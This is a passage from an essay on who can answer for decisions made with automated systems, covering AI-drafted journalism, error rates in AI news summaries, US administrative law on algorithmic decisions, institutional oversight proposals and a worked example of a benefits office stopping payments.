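Somebody can also fully answer for an article in which AI wrote every sentence. In August 2026 the investor Stanley Druckenmiller used AI for an opinion piece in the *Wall Street Journal* about the US Treasury's purchases of its own bonds. "My name is on the piece," he said afterwards. "It's my message." According to Tobitt, the paper's opinion editor defended him by arguing that nobody could doubt the opinion was genuine. Readers might still have liked to know that he had used AI. But if Druckenmiller can defend his argument when a Treasury official attacks it, he is in much the same position as a judge who decides a case and lets a clerk draft the ruling.

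### News that no editor approved

In late 2024, Apple's phones began to summarize notifications from news apps, though Apple employed no editor for the summaries. One that appeared under the BBC's logo contained the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this, but all it could do was complain in public until Apple acted. Apple first promised to label the summaries more clearly, then suspended them for news apps in January 2025 after further errors. Later that year it brought them back for users who choose them, with a warning that a summary may change the meaning of a headline.

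An AI assistant that answers a question about the news makes all three decisions at once, because it picks the sources, writes the answer and delivers it to one reader. In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess about 3,000 such answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31 per cent, and 20 per cent had major problems with accuracy. Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

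Those figures describe the free versions of products that have since changed a great deal, so they are a poor guide to how often assistants are wrong today. The assessors also worked for organisations that compete with the assistants for readers, and they did not test their own broadcasts in the same way. The study is better evidence of a gap in accountability that would remain even if the models became more accurate. When an assistant misquotes a minister, the broadcaster can't correct the answer because it doesn't know who received the misquote. Article 50(4) doesn't help either, since the European Commission does not regard a news summary as published if only the person who asked for it can see it.

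People say they are more comfortable with news made by journalists than with news made by AI. In a 2025 survey of six countries by the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford, 62 per cent were comfortable with news made entirely by people, 43 per cent with news made mostly by people with some help from AI, 21 per cent with news made mostly by AI with some human oversight, and 12 per cent with news made by AI alone. These figures measure perceived legitimacy, not whether the oversight works. Respondents seemed to doubt that it does, since only a third thought that journalists always or often check what AI produces before publishing it. The survey took place shortly after the *Sun-Times* supplement appeared.

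### Newspapers got things wrong before

Journalism had serious failures of accountability before AI, including in the British press. In 1989 the *Sun* falsely accused Liverpool football supporters of robbing the dead after the crush at Hillsborough stadium, and its editor kept his job until 1994.

In a more recent case, the *Telegraph*'s website ran an article in May 2025 about a couple who earned £345,000 a year and could no longer afford five holidays because of private school fees. One reader complained to IPSO that he didn't believe the family existed. The photographs came from picture agencies and dated from 2012 and 2014, and he found it implausible that such a couple would baulk at paying their gardener another £15 a year. The paper removed the article within seven hours but did not publish an apology until 18 June, nineteen days after it learned of the complaint. The apology admitted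 that the paper had been unable to verify the details. IPSO ruled the next spring, and The Poke's *The correction to this Daily Telegraph 'private school fees' story* (2026) reproduces the ruling. The complaint does not mention AI, which a newspaper doesn't need in order to publish a story about people who don't exist.

The comparison that Perlman asked for doesn't clearly favour the old newsroom. In some ways the *Sun-Times* answered faster and more frankly than the *Telegraph*. That may be because a list of imaginary books is embarrassing and easy to check, and we only hear about the inventions that somebody notices. AI mainly changes how much effort it takes to produce a plausible story. A reporter who makes up a family has to spend an afternoon on it and knows what he has done, so an editor who questions him may get the truth. With fifty machine-assisted stories a day, an invention can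 get into print without anyone knowing it was made up.

Machines have also written news for years without much trouble. In 2014 the Associated Press, an American news agency, began using software to turn companies' quarterly results into short reports, and went from covering about 300 companies a quarter to about 3,000. Elizabeth Blankespoor and her co-authors later found that investors traded more in the shares of companies that the agency had not covered before. In 2015 the software wrongly reported that Netflix's share price had fallen by 71 per cent that year, when it had more than doubled, because the program had not allowed for a seven-for-one share split. In 2017 the *Los Angeles Times* had to delete an automated alert about a large California earthquake from 1925.

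Both errors were easy to spot and fix, because somebody could compare the report with a share price or a calendar. The agency's editors had also decided in advance what an earnings report should contain, so they could answer for the template, just as the people who set a fixed speeding fine can answer for its amount. Reporting a company's quarterly profit takes little judgement, but deciding what mattered in a vice-presidential debate takes a lot, as does deciding whether a man with three months' back pay is a cheat. A newspaper with too few editors could let software publish the company results and use the time saved to have a reporter telephone the father.

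## Whether institutions can answer in place of an individual

An editor who designs the template for an earnings report can answer for three thousand articles made from it without reading any of them. The director of a benefits office could similarly argue that her staff chose its software, tested it and know how often it goes wrong, so she can justify how it treats families in general, and no officer has to judge the father's case. If that is a good enough answer, the second premise is wrong, because an authority can be accountable for a decision that required judgement even though nobody judged the case.

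Ministers and companies already answer for things they didn't personally do. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a food company complained that an official had signed the order to requisition its factory without any minister considering it. The English Court of Appeal held that ministers can't decide everything themselves, that the official's decision counted as the minister's, and that the minister answered for it to Parliament. Similarly, a haulage company has to pay when one of its drivers carelessly hits a cyclist, even if its directors had no part in the accident.

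In both examples, though, the institution could answer for someone's judgement. The official had considered the factory, and the driver was steering the lorry. The examples don't show that an institution can answer for a case nobody considered.

### What American law might allow

Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argue in *Regulating by Robot* that American agencies could let machine-learning systems make many decisions without breaking existing law. They start with the rule that Congress may hand power to an agency only if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Courts have accepted principles as vague as acting in the public interest. A machine-learning system needs an *objective function*, which states in numbers what the system should achieve. Coglianese and Lehr argue that this must be lawful too, because it is much more exact than principles courts have already accepted.

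They compare such a system to a thermometer. An official who uses one to work out how cold to keep fish hasn't given the thermometer any power, since she decides what to measure and what to do about the reading. Officials can also switch an algorithm off or change its goal.

The comparison works well for the father's income, which the software measured correctly, but badly for the word "unreasonable", which no instrument measures. Coglianese and Lehr accept that value judgements make the most important policy decisions unsuitable for automation, and expect algorithms to take over routine ones. But stopping a housing benefit is a very routine decision, and the father's case still needs a value judgement.

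Their second question is whether people must get a hearing before they lose something. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), American courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much extra safeguards would reduce it, and what those safeguards would cost the government. Software with a low error rate therefore strengthens the case for skipping a prior hearing. In *Mathews*, appeals had reversed 3.3 per cent of decisions, and the Supreme Court let the government stop disability benefits before a hearing. Courts have never set a maximum acceptable error rate. One accepted a rate of 4.4 per cent, and another called the risk "slight" at almost 19 per cent.

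Coglianese and Lehr point out that reversals undercount mistakes, because some people who wrongly lose a benefit never appeal. Suppose an office stops 10,000 families' benefits a year, 500 of them wrongly, and only 50 of the 500 appeal and win. Its reversal rate is 0.5 per cent, but its error rate is 5 per cent. They suggest a delay between the software's prediction and the loss of the benefit, so that people can ask for a hearing first. That would help the father more than any statistic would, but only if he knew to ask.

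He may not fit Coglianese and Lehr's argument anyway. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that before welfare payments stop, recipients must be able to appear in person in front of the official who decides. Coglianese and Lehr concede that this decision might still rule out machine learning for state welfare benefits. A family that needs the money for rent looks more like the claimants in *Goldberg* than those in *Mathews*, whose disability benefits did not depend on being poor. So for the kind of decision that matters most to this argument, American law already comes close to the second premise.

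### What only an institution can answer for

Coglianese and Lehr have a stronger case where the fault lies in the system. They suggest that independent statisticians or an expert committee examine the learning algorithm, probably before the agency starts using it, because a claimant can't examine it alone and neither can most lawyers.

The British Post Office scandal supports them. Courts convicted hundreds of people who ran post office branches after accounting software called Horizon wrongly showed money missing. People judged each case separately, and most defendants could not show that the software was at fault. In 2019, after 555 branch operators sued together, a High Court judge examined Horizon itself and found that its bugs could create false shortfalls.

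Some value judgements also belong to the institution. Suppose the office uses a model that estimates the probability *p* that a family is no longer entitled to its benefit. Somebody has to decide how much worse it is to stop a benefit wrongly than to pay one wrongly. If it is *k* times worse, the office should stop the payment only when

*p* > *k* × (1 − *p*), which is the same as *p* > *k* / (*k* + 1).

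The office stops payments above 50 per cent when *k* is 1 and above 83 per cent when *k* is 5. An individual officer shouldn't choose *k*, because families would face different standards depending on who opened the file. Coglianese and Lehr ask who should have the power to set such a number and whether the public should be told about it. They also warn against leaving the programming to junior analysts, because senior officials are the ones who answer to elected politicians.

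Coglianese has since become more confident. Coglianese and Lehr (2018) argue in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* that such systems can meet legal and public demands for transparency. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2021) suggests that responsible automation might serve expertise and democratic accountability better than present arrangements. That is a low standard, because present arrangements treated Dutch parents badly.

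But an account of how a system works explains the father's case only if his outcome follows from something the office had already decided. A fixed speeding fine usually passes this test, since anyone who can defend the rule and the camera can defend the fine. The father's case would pass too if the office had considered back pay beforehand and decided whether to count it in the months when he earned it. The director could then explain that choice, and the father could challenge it. In the story, nobody thought about back pay. The director can truthfully tell him that the software is right 95 times in 100, but that doesn't give him a reason why his own rent money should stop.

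### Justifying the system before using it

Green also wants institutions to answer, but he asks much more of them. He thinks people are bad at overseeing algorithms, so he would no longer accept human review as a justification for using them. His alternative, *institutional oversight*, has two stages.

The agency first has to justify the system in writing. It must check whether the use crosses a "red line", meaning it would be unjust however accurate the software became. Green says many critics put police facial recognition in this group. If the use is permissible, the agency asks how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is, given what is at stake. It must judge trustworthiness by tests and by openness about the code and data, regardless of how staff feel about the software.

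People should decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the software is untrustworthy. The software should mostly decide when it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, and too much human involvement could then make the results worse. In the mixed cases, people decide by default, and the software may help only if careful research shows that it improves their decisions.

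If the agency wants people and software to work together, it also needs evidence that they can. Green suggests testing this first in a laboratory with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the staff who would use the software. If both tests succeed, the agency must keep monitoring, for example by checking whether staff override the software more often for one racial group than another. The default assumption is that human oversight will fail, and the agency has to prove otherwise.

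In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and can't use the system until the public or an elected body approves. Green's model for cities is an ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. Under it, a city department that wants new surveillance technology must report on the technology's uses and effects, and the council discusses the report at an open meeting before voting. For state and federal agencies, he would adapt their existing procedure for publishing draft regulations, taking comments and explaining their response.

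After a failure, this would lead people to ask first why the agency bought the system, and then why an officer missed a mistake. Green adds that leaders who had no evidence that their staff could oversee a system shouldn't be allowed to blame the staff, though he wouldn't excuse staff completely.

His proposal is a good defence against systems like Robodebt, whose averaging method any welfare lawyer could have criticised if the government had published it before using it. It is weaker when most people don't mind a harsh system. People on benefits are few and often unpopular, so a council or parliament might approve such a system after an open debate, much as the Dutch parliament accepted harsh rules on childcare benefits. The father is also unlikely to comment on a draft published two years before his factory closes.

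Green doesn't really support the objection to the second premise, either. Under his scheme, people should by default make decisions about the housing benefit, which has accurate income data and an "unreasonable" clause. The institution would answer for using the software, but a person would still decide the case.

### The trap in adding a person

An institution that does keep a person involved in its decisions has to answer for how it uses her. Crootof and colleagues describe a mistake they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A regulator notices that software handles unusual cases badly and adds a person because people are flexible, assuming the combination will have the strengths of both. It can just as easily have the weaknesses of both. The person's prejudices can make the software less consistent, and the software's speed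 can leave her no time to be flexible.

Distrusting an automated system can be as dangerous as trusting it. The captain of the American destroyer *John S. McCain* had seen his ship's new navigation system go wrong repeatedly, so he often ran it in a backup manual mode. That mode switched off some built-in safeguards, which helped make the ship's fatal collision in 2017 possible. His distrust was reasonable, and telling him to be more alert would not have addressed the problem.

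Whether a person can use their own judgement also depends on the institutions around them. Many American states require doctors to consult a monitoring program before they prescribe opioids. The company behind one widely used risk score insisted that the score doesn't replace a doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing, and researchers worry that the tool flags cancer patients as people shopping around for drugs. More training wouldn't free her to use her judgement, because the threat of prosecution would remain.

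Crootof and colleagues therefore want regulators to treat the person, the machine and the organisation as one system, and they cite American railways as an existing example. Federal rules cover equipment that automatically stops a train to prevent an accident. Its designers must plan for a driver who forgets things and can absorb only a limited amount of information. They must give her something active to do to keep her attention from drifting, warn her early enough to act, and tell her what the system has done and why. The rules even limit a display to seven colours and require urgent information to appear in the middle of it. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that somebody can later compare them with what happened.

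That last rule would be easy to apply to a benefits office. Before starting, the office would have to put its expectations in writing, for example that officers will spend ten minutes on each file and catch six mistakes in ten. If a check a year later found that they spent 29 seconds on each file and caught one mistake in ten, the director would have to answer for the difference.

Other parts wouldn't transfer so well. Crootof and colleagues admit that this kind of regulation is expensive and comes from industries where failures kill people. It is also easier to regulate failures that everyone can identify, such as train crashes. An office can't count its "unreasonable" decisions in the same way, and Crootof and colleagues doubt that regulators can easily write rules that protect something like dignity.

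They also complained that the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act divided duties between the company that builds a system and the organisation that uses it, leaving nobody responsible for the whole. The final Act partly fixes this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

### Five ways to answer for a stopped benefit

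Crootof and colleagues note that other tools, such as audits, rights to contest a decision, and rules that make companies bear the costs of harm, sometimes work better than putting a person in the loop. The table compares five arrangements in the invented office that stops 10,000 benefits a year, 500 of them wrongly. The costs are also invented, and are only rough estimates. *Strict liability* means that whoever operates the software pays for the harm it does, even if nobody was careless.

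| Arrangement | Who explains | To whom | Consequence | Yearly cost | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An officer approves every case | The officer who signed | The family, then a tribunal | The tribunal reverses her decision, and she may face discipline | 1,700 hours at ten minutes a file, 6,700 at forty | Cases that look ordinary on the screen, and patterns across files |
| An officer hears appeals on request | The officer who hears the appeal | Families who appeal | The office restores the payment | 200 hours for 300 appeals | Families who don't appeal |
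| Auditors check a sample | The office's managers | The auditors, then parliament | A critical report, perhaps an order to fix the software | 400 hours for 200 files | Rare kinds of case, and most individual ones |
| A named official answers for the system | That official | A regulator or parliament | A fine or the loss of her post | One senior salary | Mistakes too few to show in the statistics |
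| The operator is strictly liable | Nobody has to | A court, if a family claims | Compensation | €25,000 if 50 families each claim €500 | Harm that nobody claims for or that money can't repair |

Having a person approve every case takes the most staff time, but it is the only arrangement in which somebody might telephone the father before he loses anything. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, doubts that it can ever work at scale. He argues that an organisation with enough staff to justify each decision as their own wouldn't need the software. That is too strong, since software that collects the father's records could cut forty minutes' work to ten. But his objection does apply to an office that bought the software to eliminate those ten minutes as well.

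Appeals cost the office little because few people bring them. An appeal gives the father what the second premise requires, an officer who has judged his case and can explain the decision, but only after a delay. If his payment continued until the officer decided, he would lose no money by waiting. The office would lose some money to families who appeal only to gain a few extra weeks of payments, but that seems a fair price when the alternative is missed rent.

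Audits are good at finding common mistakes. In a random sample of 200 files, the auditors should find about ten wrong decisions, enough to estimate that the software is wrong between 2 and 8 per cent of the time. They are much less likely to find a rare mistake like the one in the father's case. If 20 of the 10,000 families have back pay like his, the chance that the sample contains none of them is about two in three (0.998 to the power of 200). The auditors could look specifically at families whose income suddenly jumped, but somebody would first have to suspect that the software mishandles those cases.

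An audit is also effective only if someone with power acts on it. Clyde gives the example of Facebook, whose own researchers found that some of its algorithms spread extremism. Their findings reached Mark Zuckerberg, who, according to Clyde, decided against making adequate changes.

Clyde would put the burden on the executives and engineers who run a system, because reviewers get the responsibility without the power. British regulators do something similar in banking, where they hold named senior managers responsible for particular areas of a bank. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and in 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that a key supplier was ready. He had to answer for his own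 judgement about the supplier, not about any customer's account.

Strict liability requires no explanation, so it isn't accountability on Bovens's definition. It could still make the office more careful, but how much more depends on how many families claim. If each wrong decision costs a family €500, the 500 families lose €250,000 in total, but the office pays only €25,000 if one family in ten claims. To match the families' total loss, the office would have to pay each claimant €5,000, ten times what that family lost. Existing law on defective products wouldn't help the father. The EU's 2024 directive extends that law to software, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, and he has lost only money.

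### Where an institution's answer runs out

Four of the five arrangements let software stop the payment without an officer, and three of those four depend partly on someone noticing a mistake and complaining. People who have just lost their income will find this hard. They may be ill or frightened of the office, and the father might reasonably think the letter is correct, since his income was above the limit. According to the families' complaint, hardly any of the patients in the UnitedHealth dispute appealed. When an institution relies on appeals, the people it has harmed most are therefore the least likely to report the mistake. The institution can partly correct for this by calling families, but an officer who makes those calls is beginning to judge the case.

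Penalties for an organisation may also affect nobody inside it. The state owns the Post Office, so taxpayers have funded more than £1 billion in compensation for the victims of Horizon, and some of those victims are presumably taxpayers themselves. When a private company pays, its owners lose money. Holding a named official responsible addresses this problem better than fining a public body, as long as she has the budget and authority to fix the software. If she doesn't, she becomes a more senior moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures she couldn't prevent.

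The reply most relevant to the second premise is that nobody at the level of the system can refuse in a single case. The director can switch the software off for all 10,000 families, or write an exception for everyone with back pay, but she can't decide that the rule would be wrong for this one family without opening the file and doing the officer's job. Bovens and Zouridis relied on hardship clauses to soften rigid systems, but someone has to apply a hardship clause, so their institutional solution still depends on a person judging individual cases.

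These replies are weak in the case of a fixed speeding fine. Issuing one takes no judgement, the driver can get his money back, and there are so many fines that having a person judge each one would cost more than the added protection is worth. A driver who was rushing someone to hospital may deserve to have his fine cancelled, but he can ask for that afterwards and lose very little by waiting. For decisions like these, an official who answers for the system, an audit and an easy appeal are probably enough.

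They are strong when a decision requires discretion and nobody can undo the harm. If software wrongly recommends taking a child from her parents, a successful appeal two years later doesn't give the family those years back, and auditing the case would only help other families. Someone with the power to refuse has to judge the case before anyone acts on the recommendation.

Both conditions matter. A train's automatic brake prevents irreversible harm, but no passenger wants it to wait for a person's judgement, because deciding whether to stop before a collision takes no discretion. A council that gives out €40 grants for school uniforms may use a lot of discretion, but an officer doesn't need to read every application first if parents can have a refusal reconsidered within a week.

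The housing benefit falls between these examples. The office can repay the money in July, but by then the family may have been evicted. The decision takes no judgement for most of the 10,000 families but a good deal for a few, like the father's, and the software can't reliably tell which ones. The office could let software handle the ordinary cases, send every sudden jump in income to an officer, and keep paying until she has spoken to the family. The director would then answer for which cases reach an officer, and the officer for her decisions. A family would still lose its benefit without anyone having thought about it if nobody foresaw its trouble and it didn't complain.
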